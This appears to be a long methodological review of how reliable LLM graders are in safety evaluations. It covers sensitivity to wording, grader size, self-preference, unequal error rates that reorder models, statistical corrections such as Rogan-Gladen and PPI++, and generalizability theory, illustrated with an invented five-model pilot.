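GPT-5.4 mini changed 7 to 9 per cent of its verdicts after each kind of rewrite, but it changed almost as many with no rewrite, so the subtraction removes most of its apparent sensitivity to wording. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek, at 9.1 per cent. The paper's summary gives this as the maximum for equivalent rewrites, but its results list 10.4 per cent for Gemini after changes in sentence structure. The Gemini figures leave out many replies that the researchers couldn't parse. Counting those as changed verdicts would raise Gemini's average from 7.6 to 26.6 per cent.

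The lenient policy's effect was almost entirely to make the graders less severe. Of the 516 verdicts that changed across the five graders, 515 went from unsafe to safe.

Weng and colleagues' numbers don't support their conclusion that graders respond to real and cosmetic changes in a policy with "comparable strength". Even for Gemini, the least stable of the five graders, the lenient policy changed nearly five times as many verdicts as an equivalent rewrite did. Ambiguous cases make up only about a tenth of one source, but the researchers deliberately made them half of the sample they took from it, so the lenient policy probably changed more verdicts than it would on ordinary data. Equivalent rewrites had an effect even on clear cases alone, where they changed 2.7 to 6.5 per cent of verdicts for the four smaller graders.

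GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model among the graders, showed no extra changes after equivalent rewrites. This is encouraging for teams that can afford a strong grader, but the model was tested mainly on one policy. With a second, differently structured policy, GPT-5.4 mini went from the smallest effect among the four smaller graders to the largest. A team therefore has to test its own grader with its own instructions rather than rely on a published list of stable graders.

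Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed 2.5 to 10.5 per cent of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. A team that updates the grader's instructions between rounds should therefore regrade the old answers, even if only the header has changed.

The study didn't rank any tested models, so it can't show whether the changed verdicts would reorder them. A 4 per cent rate of change would affect two or three of a model's 60 verdicts. If they all changed in the same direction for every model, the ranking would hold. Any two graders shared fewer than a fifth of the records on which their verdicts changed, which suggests that a second grader can expose unstable verdicts that a second wording alone would miss.

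A related tool, the Judge Reliability Harness (2026), tests graders by changing the format and wording of the answers they mark. Weng and colleagues point out that it does not change the grading instructions.

### How much the size of the grader matters

A pilot team may want to use a small grader to save money. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this choice in SimpleAudit, a tool the team built for comparing models in settings that have no safety benchmark, such as Norwegian public services. A model called the auditor plays the user and talks to the tested model for several turns. The grader then rates the conversation on a five-step scale, which the tool converts to a score from 0 to 100, with 100 the safest. The main experiment used eight scenarios, with Qwen3.5 models of 4 to 122 billion parameters in all three roles. The tested models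 included copies without the usual refusal behaviour.

The researchers report a statistic called partial eta-squared. For each factor, it is the variation that the factor explains, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The values were 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the grader. They add up to more than 1 because each has its own denominator, so they aren't shares of the total. Converted to shares, they come to roughly 38 per cent for the tested model, 14 for the auditor, 12 for the grader and 36 unexplained. (The conversion is approximate because small graders never marked larger models, so the design was unbalanced.)

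The 12 per cent attributed to the grader mostly reflects differences in how severely graders score. The analysis estimates a separate effect for each role but has no term for interactions between roles, so it counts them in the unexplained part, along with random variation between runs. The tested model had the largest influence on the score, but the figures don't measure how often changing the grader would reorder the models. Gautam and colleagues argue that most of the grader's effect disappears when models are compared, though they acknowledge that they haven't measured how much.

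Small graders were clearly too lenient with serious failures. The 4-billion-parameter grader passed or rated as low risk 44 per cent of the conversations that GPT-5 had rated as critical or high risk. The 35- and 122-billion-parameter graders missed about 10 per cent, and GPT-5 itself missed 4 per cent when it graded them again. GPT-5 isn't a human standard, but a grader that misses almost half of the serious cases could easily change a ranking, for instance if one model's failures are blatant and another's are subtle.

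The choice of auditor affected the comparison even more. Strong auditors lowered the scores of all the safe models, and with GPT-5 as the auditor those scores were nearly the same. The invented pilot avoids this problem because every model gets the same fixed prompts.

Gautam and colleagues also recommend running each test ten times, because they found that scores settle to within about one point by then. That figure is too optimistic, because they compared averages of one to nine runs with the average of all ten, which included those same runs. For safe models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, and a set of nine was 0.9 points away. But leaving out one run in ten always moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, and 8.3 divided by nine is 0.9, so any data would have shown the same improvement. Compared with the average of unlimited fresh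 runs, a ten-run score for one scenario would typically be about 2.8 points off. An average over several scenarios would be more precise, so ten runs may well be enough to detect large gaps between models.

### Rankings that survived a change of grader

In some studies, changing the grader made almost no difference. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then regraded 437,508 stored answers from nine models. The two graders agreed on 99.6 per cent of them (kappa 0.99), and no model's overall score differed by more than 0.22 percentage points.

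The Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the nine models was 0.98, which is what swapping one pair of neighbouring models would give. The two graders therefore agreed almost perfectly, but their rankings were not identical.

Grading was easy in this audit because the grader saw the correct answer and only had to work out what the model had answered. About 85 per cent of the questions were multiple choice. Kappa between the two graders fell to 0.83 on answers that GPT-5.4 and a simple text-matching rule graded differently. These answers are likely to be harder to read. The benchmarks also measure knowledge and skill rather than safety, so the graders never had to decide what counts as harmful.

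The same audit contains an extreme case of interaction, in a benchmark whose software scores each answer by several text-matching rules. A small model called Primus-Merged got 0.3 per cent when its answer had to match the correct option exactly, and 80.0 per cent when the answer only had to begin with it. A model that answers with a single letter would get the same score under both rules, so the exact-match rule penalises only models that write more. A safety grader given only the beginning of each answer could treat models just as unequally if one of them tends to refuse first and comply later.

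*K-Bench* is a middle case, because it has no answer key but its ranking mostly held when the grader changed. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out 178 scientific requests from users of their company's platform. Three graders from different developers opened the files each model produced and scored the results out of ten. The strictest grader rated 22.2 per cent of the runs fully successful and the most lenient 48.9 per cent, but all three ranked the nine models in almost the same order.

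The exception was first place. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 8.04 across the three graders and Claude Opus 5 averaged 7.62, but two of the graders put Opus 5 first. The third was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which gave Opus 5 a score 1.8 points lower than the other graders did. That difference decided first place, because the averages were only 0.42 points apart. Brueckner and colleagues therefore describe the top of their table as unresolved.

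The rest of the ranking was stable largely because the gaps between models were wide. Average scores for scientific accuracy ranged from 3.6 to 8.1. The weakest model's transcripts broke off early in 65 per cent of its runs, usually because it had reached the limit on how much text it could process, and any grader can recognise such work as incomplete. In a statistical model based on pairwise comparisons, only one pair of neighbouring models had overlapping uncertainty ranges. In Zhang's study, by contrast, the average scores of GLM-5 and Sonnet across all the wordings were less than two points apart.

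Random disagreements between graders also matter less when there are more answers. Suppose two graders disagree on four of each model's 60 answers, and each disagreement is equally likely to go in either direction. Switching graders then typically changes the gap between two models by √8, or 2.8 answers, which is about as large as the three-answer gap between B and C. In the cybersecurity audit, which had 48,612 answers per model, a disagreement rate of 0.4 per cent would typically change a gap by about 20 answers, or only 0.04 percentage points. More data doesn't reduce the effect of consistent differences, such as a grader always counting B's background information as harmful.

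Safety pilots usually have contested answers, models with similar scores and little data, so Zhang's results are probably a better guide to these pilots than the cybersecurity audit. The gap between A and E is large enough to be an exception.

### A check on the stored answers

A pilot team can test its ranking without collecting new answers. It needs a second grader from a different developer, preferably one that isn't among the tested models, and a second wording of the instructions with the same definition of harm. Both graders then mark all 300 stored answers under both wordings. The team already has one of these four sets of verdicts, so the other three take 900 calls. Regrading the 300 answers with the original grader and wording gives a baseline.

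Suppose the invented pilot gives these counts of harmful answers out of 60:

| Tested model | Grader 1, wording 1 | Grader 1, wording 2 | Grader 2, wording 1 | Grader 2, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 9 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| D | 12 | 15 | 13 | 16 |
| E | 21 | 26 | 22 | 27 |
| Average | 10.2 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 14.2 |

With the new wording, either grader marks about three more answers per model as harmful, but no two models swap places. The new grader marks only one more per model on average, yet it reverses the order of B and C under both wordings. A team that looked only at these averages would have worried about the new wording and trusted the new grader.

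If the plain regrade changed B's count by at most one, ordinary noise is unlikely to explain the four extra answers that the second grader marked harmful. Someone should then read the answers from B and C on which the graders disagree. If these all share a feature that the definition of harm doesn't cover, such as general background after a refusal, the team should decide how to treat it, amend the definition and regrade all five models. If the disputed answers have nothing in common, the fairest result is a tie between B and C.

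A check in which no pair changes places is weaker evidence of a stable ranking than it seems. Two of Zhang's wordings, picked at random, would have shown that the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet was unstable only 27 per cent of the time, and four would have done so 58 per cent of the time. It therefore helps to look at how much the gaps changed as well as which pairs swapped. In the table, C and D keep their order in all four columns, but they are only three answers apart under the first grader. Changing the grader moved the gap between B and C by five answers, so a different second grader could plausibly have reversed C and D too.

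## Grader errors that favour one model over another

When two graders rank models B and C in different orders, the team needs human verdicts to tell which order is right. It has to compare each grader's verdicts with the human ones separately for each model, because a grader that is right about most answers can still rank two models in the wrong order.

### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it marks harmful. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks harmful. If p is the tested model's true rate of harmful answers, the grader will on average report:

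observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

The pilot ranks C as safer than D, but suppose D is actually safer. The grader catches 90 per cent of the harmful answers from both models, but it wrongly flags more of D's safe answers as harmful, perhaps because D explains its refusals at length.

| Tested model | True rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Rightly marked harmful | Wrongly marked harmful | Observed rate |
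|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 14% | 0.9 | 2% | 12.6% | 1.7% | 14.3% |
| D | 10% | 0.9 | 10% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 18.0% |

On 60 prompts, the grader would mark an average of 8.6 of C's answers and 10.8 of D's as harmful, which closely matches the pilot's counts of nine and 12. Half of the D answers marked as harmful would be harmless. The grader would still judge about 97 per cent of C's answers and 90 per cent of D's correctly, and a team that checked it on both models' answers together would report an accuracy of about 93 per cent.

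A larger pilot would make the mistake look more certain. The next table shows how often C would appear safer than D, and how often that difference would be significant at the 5 per cent level in an unpaired test.

| Prompts per model | Chance of the wrong order | Chance of a significant difference in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 66% | 8% |
| 600 | 95% | 41% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 89% |

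With more prompts, the observed rates converge to 14.3 and 18 per cent, and the confidence interval narrows around a difference that ranks the two models in the wrong order.

This can happen only if the grader's error rates differ between the two models. If its sensitivity and false-positive rate were the same for both, the observed gap would be the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity − false-positive rate). Like random verdict flips, equal error rates shrink the gap but keep its direction, as long as the grader does better than chance. The difference needn't be large to reverse the order. With the other figures unchanged, the order reverses once D's false-positive rate passes 5.9 per cent.

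When models seldom misbehave, false alarms distort the observed rate of misbehaviour far more than missed harms do. At a true rate of 10 per cent, raising the grader's false-positive rate by ten points adds nine points to the observed rate, while lowering its sensitivity by ten points removes only one. At a true rate of 80 per cent, the same changes add two points and remove eight. A grader that is good enough for one kind of safety test can therefore give misleading results in another.

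### Apologies, length and style

Models differ in how they write, so a grader that reacts to style will make different errors on different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 graders on answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other sensitive subjects. The graders compared two answers at a time and chose the safer one or declared a tie. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one began with an apologetic refusal. The only correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic answer, which won 97 percentage points more often than it lost. Command R favoured the answer without the apology by 49 points, and the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

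A more realistic test paired answers from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's answers. This raised that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader and lowered it by 8 points with Command R. An apologetic model could rank higher or lower depending on the grader, even if its answers were no safer.

Answer length had little effect on the graders' verdicts. When the researchers had a model reword answers at greater length without changing their meaning, no grader's win rates moved by more than about two points, and the graders that did react in the tie test mostly preferred the shorter version. Norman and colleagues found much the same on general chat comparisons, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict stayed below 0.011 for all 21 graders, though they warn that they used only one set of instructions. A longer answer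 can also contain more harmful detail, in which case a harsher verdict is not an error.

The graders in *Safer or Luckier?* date from 2024, and a difference in style probably stands out more when a grader compares two versions side by side. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) graded single answers, as the invented pilot does. The researchers had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers as bullet points, news or stories, and asked people to label the new versions. These labels matched the original labels at least 99 per cent of the time. Four graders built for safety work then marked both the original and rewritten answers. The table compares the results for the original answers with those for the story versions.

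| Grader | Harmful answers missed: original | Harmful answers missed: story | Harmless answers flagged: original | Harmless answers flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench classifier missed six of the 50 harmful answers in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.023 or less regardless of how many answers the classifier missed in both forms. WildGuard's misses rose from one to six, which is not a significant increase in a sample of this size.

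In a pilot with few harmful answers, the change in false alarms would matter more than the jump in missed harms, which is the paper's headline result. If these error rates applied to a model whose answers are harmful 10 per cent of the time, the HarmBench classifier would flag 28.6 per cent of its plain answers and 19 per cent of the same content told as stories. Missed harms account for 2.4 points of that drop, and fewer false alarms account for the other 7.2. Flat refusals are probably easier to grade than the harmless answers in this set, so both percentages should be lower in practice.

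A more precise definition of harm may not fix such errors. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 graders and found that they could learn from new information but seldom changed a verdict when the definition of safety they were given differed from the one they applied by default. Weng and colleagues' graders, by contrast, responded strongly to a more lenient policy. The results may differ because the studies used different kinds of material or policy. A team that changes its definition should check whether the disputed verdicts have changed.

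### Graders that mark their own family

A grader may favour a tested model from the same developer, perhaps because the two write alike. This bias is hard to measure, since high scores may also reflect good answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a grader's scores for its own answers with reference verdicts on the same answers, rather than with its scores for other models' answers.

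The clearest evidence that graders favour some models over others comes from outside safety. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked sets of eight answers to medical questions. On average, graders placed answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than graders from other families placed the same answers. Because the answers are the same, their quality can't explain the difference. The average includes graders ranking their own answers, so the bias towards other models in their family may be smaller.

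Graders differ in whether they favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders did so after controlling for quality, while Llama and Mistral graders did not. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a ratio that excludes the grader's own answers and is above 1 when the grader gives other models in its family too much credit. The ratio for GPT-5 was 11.91 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. On the medical conversations of HealthBench, it was 0.72 for Llama Maverick, which graded models in its family more harshly than it graded others.

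In safety grading, the evidence for family favouritism is weak. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, recalculated the tested models' failure rates using each of its graders alone. The comparison between models changed no more than it did between repeated runs, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only grader. Gemini was the least stable grader and agreed least with human annotators, so general unreliability could explain the exception.

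*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of models acting as mental-health counsellors, also reports no sign of favouritism, but its evidence can't rule it out. As graders, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite agreed on 60 per cent of verdicts about GPT-3.5 and 62 per cent about Gemini 2.5. The paper argues that favouritism would have raised agreement on OpenAI's models. But if GPT-4o mini had been lenient with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had not, the two graders would have agreed less often. Checking for favouritism also requires knowing which grader was more lenient when they disagreed.

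For a pilot, the cautious choice is still a grader from a developer with no model in the test. This removes one possible source of unequal errors, but not those that come from style.

### How accuracy varies with the tested model

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has the largest set of human labels on this question. The researchers gave four open models 100 HarmBench requests, both plain and with several kinds of automated attack. People labelled 6,642 answers on a five-point scale, from a clear refusal to full compliance, and the team counted the top three points as harmful. Four older open graders marked the same answers.

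On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders were on average only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half of the time. Their accuracy also depended on the tested model. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45 per cent of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58 per cent of those from the larger Gemma model. Overall, the graders were slightly less accurate on the smaller models' answers.

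These figures come from hard cases, because people labelled only the answers that an automatic grader, StrongREJECT, had already marked harmful. Most answers in a normal test are plain refusals, which graders seldom get wrong, and this screening removed nearly all of them. It also removed any harmful answers that StrongREJECT had missed, so the study can't show how many harmful answers go undetected in a complete test. The abstract reports performance near random chance, which is easy to misread as applying to all safety grading.

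Hard cases can still decide a ranking. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 screened answers harmful, or 22 per cent. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) Suppose that 20 per cent of D's harmless answers are of this difficult kind, compared with only 4 per cent of C's, and that the grader flags half of the difficult ones and none of the easy ones. Its false-positive rates are then 10 per cent for D and 2 per cent for C, as in the worked reversal. The rates differ even if the grader treats both models the same way, because D writes more answers that look harmful but aren't.

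Some of the measured errors may come from different definitions of "harmful". The labellers looked at whether the model was trying to comply, so they counted instructions as harmful even if they would fail in practice. A grader that counts only usable information as harmful would disagree with the labellers on those responses even when it applied its own definition correctly.

Accuracy also varied between requests and between categories of harm. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the graders judged most accurately, average accuracy rose to 70 per cent. They chose those requests using the same labels they used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be smaller on new answers. Dropping difficult requests also changes what the benchmark measures, and could remove the requests on which the tested models differ.

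### Why a better grader is not enough

Choosing a grader with good published results doesn't replace this work, because those results can transfer poorly to other tasks. Norman and colleagues compared 21 graders on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, neither of which concerns safety. On MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons with human votes, the graders matched the human choice 79 to 85 per cent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth there by kappa, but 20th on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers.

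Plain agreement does overstate quality, as the paper warns, but the paper's figures exaggerate the effect. On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than percentage agreement, and the paper attributes the gap to chance. But if three outcomes are equally common, 85 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78, far above the reported 0.38 to 0.51. Much of the gap probably arises because the percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties.

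Better instructions can bring a grader's scores closer to those of experts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of instructing a grader, using essays, two biology tasks and HarmBench answers. Putting the whole marking guide into a single prompt worked best, reducing the average distance from expert scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Splitting the guide into separate criteria and having software rewrite the prompt both did consistently worse than simpler approaches.

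The RAND team also found its best grader about as accurate as people without expert training, at less than a thousandth of the cost. That comparison involved three people per task and covered only essays and biology, so it provides little evidence about grading harmful answers. The HarmBench part used 596 answers from 24 models, about 25 per model, which is too few to show whether a grader favours one of them.

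### Correcting the observed rates

If the team knows a grader's error rates for a model, it can solve the formula for the true rate. Epidemiologists have long used the result, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to correct for imperfect medical tests:

corrected rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For D, this gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10 per cent. For C, it gives (0.143 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 14 per cent, and the order is right again.

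Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, with error rates estimated from human-labelled answers. It works even when the labelled set and the test contain different shares of harmful answers, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both.

The correction needs separate labels for each tested model. In the example, a team that estimated the error rates once and used them for every model might find an average false-positive rate of 6 per cent. The corrected rates would then be 9.9 per cent for C and 14.3 per cent for D, so the correction would widen the gap in the wrong direction.

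*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real answers. On a set of biology questions with known solutions, a Gemma model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than a Qwen model. The grader, Mistral Large, marked Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with the true gap well outside the confidence interval. Using separate error rates for each model gave a gap close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

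The interval is so wide because the correction divides by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, known as Youden's J. For Gemma's biology answers, J was only 0.09, so the division magnified small errors about elevenfold. Fiedler advises reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting any correction. Even good values don't guarantee that the correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the difference in J could have been zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

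### What 50 labels can and cannot show

Suppose people label 50 harmless answers from each model and find the same false-positive rates as in the worked example, one error in 50 for C and five in 50 for D. The table gives the Wilson interval for each false-positive rate, and the model's corrected rate at each end of that interval with everything else held fixed.

| Tested model | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Interval for the false-positive rate | Range of the corrected rate |
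|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 of 50 | 0.4 to 10.5% | 4.8 to 15.6% |
| D | 5 of 50 | 4.3 to 21.4% | 0 to 15.9% |

The ranges overlap almost completely. Lee and colleagues give a variance formula that combines this uncertainty with the error from sampling prompts. With 60 prompts and 100 labelled answers per model (50 harmless and 50 harmful), the corrected gap of four points has a standard error of 9.6 points. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error would be 5.2 points and the 95 per cent interval would run from about −6 to +14. Raising the lower end of that interval to zero would take around 330 labelled answers of each kind per model.

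For a pilot this small, it is better to have a person label every answer. Labelling all 60 answers from C and all 60 from D takes 120 labels and gives the gap between the models a standard error of 5.9 points, assuming the labels are right. The correction did worse with 200 labels because it used them to measure the grader's errors.

If the team can't read all 300 answers, it is best to start with the 51 that the grader marked harmful. Reading these gives the grader's precision, the share of its harmful verdicts that are correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies observed rates by precision to remove false alarms. In the worked example, precision is 88 per cent for C and 50 per cent for D, so the adjusted rates are 12.6 and 9 per cent. Both are too low because the grader missed some harmful answers, but the order is correct. The method fails if the grader misses many more harmful answers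 from one model than from the other, so the team should also read a random sample of the answers marked harmless.

### Combining labels with many more verdicts

With several hundred answers per model, the grader becomes more useful. Prediction-powered inference starts from human labels on a random sample of a model's answers and adjusts the result with the grader's verdicts on all of them. Fiedler writes a refined version, PPI++, as:

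estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all answers − grader's rate in the sample)

Suppose D gives 600 answers and the grader marks 18 per cent of them harmful. People read a random 100 of these answers and find 9 harmful, while the grader marked 20 of the same 100. The grader marked a slightly larger share of the sample than of the full set, so 9 per cent is probably a little too high. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 9 + 0.5 × (18 − 20), or 8 per cent.

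The software chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader is useless, λ falls towards zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. A poor grader therefore helps little, but it can't ruin the estimate as it can with the Rogan-Gladen formula. At the error rates in the worked example, 100 labels combined with unlimited verdicts give the same precision as about 420 labels alone for C, but only about 160 for D, the model that the grader handles badly.

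Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labelled answers come from a different mix than the rest, which is a concern for teams that reuse old labels. Labelling a random sample of each model's own answers avoids the problem. Fiedler found PPI++ with separate labels for each model the most dependable of the methods he compared, though it still made errors. In the biology example, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval missed the true value.

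A team may instead want to certify that a model stays below a fixed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the rate that the grader would report at that limit, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty. If D's limit is 20 per cent, a grader with D's error rates would report 26 per cent at that limit. With 600 answers and perfectly known error rates, the team could certify D at a 5 per cent risk of error if the observed rate were below 23.1 per cent. If the error rates are estimated from 50 harmful and 50 harmless labelled answers, the threshold falls to 19.5 per cent, and D only just passes with its observed 18 per cent. With the same labelled answers but 60 test answers instead of 600, the threshold falls to about 15 per cent and D fails.

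Feng and colleagues show that their method outperforms a test on the human labels alone only when the grader is good enough. They accept that prediction-powered methods are often more powerful, but prefer their own because it makes the grader's error rates explicit, which helps a team choose between graders.

### When people or panels are wrong

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth. Dev and colleagues caution against this because human graders make mistakes too. Their own standard for HarmBench adds up three people's verdicts, and the middle scores represent partial compliance, where opinions differ most. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95 per cent of the harmful-or-harmless labels. If two equally accurate graders make independent mistakes and agree 95 per cent of the time, each is wrong about 2.6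 per cent of the time. That is more than the 2 per cent false-positive rate assumed for C, so labels of this quality could not measure that rate reliably.

Agreement with human labels can also hide a grader's weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most of the safe answers in a labelled set contain an apology, a grader that only looks for apologies will agree well with people, but it will misjudge a model that apologises and then complies. They found that the graders that agreed most with people weren't necessarily the ones least affected by style.

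Some teams replace people with a panel of graders and treat agreement among them as evidence of accuracy. This works only if the graders make different mistakes. If three graders are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, but if they all err on the same answers, it stays at 80. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the graders were nearly unanimous on several requests and still disagreed with the human labels. The paper also reports each grader's accuracy on the answers that all the other graders got wrong. For three of the graders, this was between 17 and 30 per cent, compared with between 51 and 59 per cent overall. If the graders' errors were independent, the two figures would be about the same.

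Panels of graders can still reduce errors that their members don't share. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that carefully chosen panels agreed better with people and reacted less to style, though even the best remained sensitive to it. Disagreement within a panel is also an easy way to find answers that a person should read, but the team has to include some unanimous verdicts in that review to find mistakes that the graders share.

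Labellers should not know which model wrote an answer, and at least two should read each answer independently. If they still disagree after discussion, the team can calculate the ranking twice, counting the disputed answers first as harmful and then as harmless. If C and D change places, their order depends on the definition of harm, and more labels under the same definition won't settle it.

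## Dividing a budget among prompts, answers and graders

A team with money for another round of testing can spend it on more prompts, more answers to each prompt, more graders or repeated verdicts. Each of these reduces a different part of the error. The team can use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963, to work out which would reduce the total error most.

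Generalizability theory is used mainly in education, where a student's mark depends partly on the task and the examiner. For example, Song, Lee and Jiao had two human examiners and seven language models mark 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025). In a safety pilot, the tested models correspond to the students, the prompts to the essay tasks, and the graders to the examiners.

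The first step is a G study, in which every grader marks every model's answer to every prompt (a crossed design), and the team estimates how much each source of variation contributes to the differences in marks. The second step is a D study, in which the team uses those estimates to predict the error of designs it hasn't tried.

### A verdict as a sum of effects

If a harmful verdict counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the theory writes each verdict as a sum:

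verdict = overall average + model + prompt + grader + model×prompt + model×grader + prompt×grader + model×prompt×grader + noise

The pilot is meant to measure the model effect. The prompt effect is high for a prompt that gets harmful answers from every model, and the grader effect is how severe a grader is. The model×prompt effect is high if model C is unusually likely to fail on a particular prompt. The model×grader effect is the interaction that can reorder models. A prompt×grader effect occurs when, for example, a grader is strict with every model's answers about drugs. The last effect is a grader's reaction to one particular answer, and noise is the change in a grade when the same answer is regraded.

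When B and C answer the same prompts and have the same graders, the overall average and the prompt, grader and prompt×grader effects are the same for both, so they cancel out of the gap. Suppose the pilot has n prompts, k answers to each, g graders and r verdicts per grader on each answer. The error that remains is:

variance of the gap = 2 × [MP/n + A/(n×k) + MG/g + MPG/(n×k×g) + R/(n×k×g×r)]

MP, MG and MPG are the variances of the three effects that involve the model, A is the variance from sampling the answers, and R is the regrade noise. The factor of 2 appears because both models contribute. The next table shows what the budget can buy to reduce each term.

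| Source of error | More prompts | More answers per prompt | More graders | More regrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model×prompt (MP) | yes | no | no | no |
| Random answers (A) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Model×grader (MG) | no | no | yes | no |
| Reactions to single answers (MPG) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Regrade noise (R) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Regrades shrink only one term, and every other purchase shrinks that term too. More graders are the only remedy for the model-by-grader interaction.

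### The limit with one grader

As the number of prompts grows, every term of the formula except MG/g goes to zero, so with one grader the variance of the gap between two models never falls below 2 × MG. Suppose the interaction between model and grader has a standard deviation of 3 points, meaning that a grader typically scores a model 3 points higher or lower than the grader's general severity would suggest. The gap then has a standard error of at least √2 × 3, or 4.2 points. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, a measured gap must be at least 1.96 times that, or 8.3 points, however many prompts the team uses. With three graders, this minimum falls to 4.8 points.

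These gaps are just large enough to reach significance, so the benchmark would detect a true gap of that size only about half of the time. For 80 per cent power, the true gap has to be 11.9 points with one grader and 6.9 points with three.

The check on the pilot's stored answers shows how to estimate the interaction. Under the first wording, the second grader's harmful counts for models A to E differed from the first grader's by 0, +4, −1, +1 and +1. The average, +1, is the difference in the graders' severity. Subtracting it leaves −1, +3, −2, 0 and 0, whose squares add up to 14. Dividing by four, one less than the number of models, gives a variance of 3.5. Each grader contributes half of that, 1.75, whose square root is 1.3 answers out of 60, or 2.2 points.

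Some of this is chance disagreement over single answers, which more prompts would average out. If the graders disagree at random on 3 per cent of answers, that explains 1.8 of the 3.5 and leaves an interaction of about 1.5 points. The 3 points assumed here are therefore cautious, though a pilot of this size can't rule out an interaction that large.

### Ceilings measured on chat benchmarks

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured the single-grader limit using 42 systems (14 models, each in three prompt configurations) and four sets of prompts. Three sets came from the public chat benchmarks MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and Anand selected the prompts in the fourth because they separated systems well. Nine graders each scored each answer three times from 0 to 5, and the study has about 350,000 judgments in total.

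The results use the generalizability coefficient, which is the variance of the systems' true scores divided by that variance plus the error variance. A coefficient of 1 means that all the measured differences are real, and the usual minimum is 0.8. With one grader and unlimited prompts, the error variance shrinks to MG, and the coefficient reaches a ceiling:

single-grader ceiling = variance between systems / (variance between systems + MG)

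| Prompt set | Ceiling, all nine graders | Ceiling, six current graders | Graders needed for 0.8 with 30 prompts: from the nine | From the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 | 3 |
| Screened set | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |

The six current graders exclude a deliberately weak model, an older model and a duplicate that ran through a different provider. Anand treats the results from these six as the main ones because a team would be unlikely to use the other three. Even with these six, MT-Bench's ceiling is 0.798, so a single grader can't reach 0.8 however many prompts are used.

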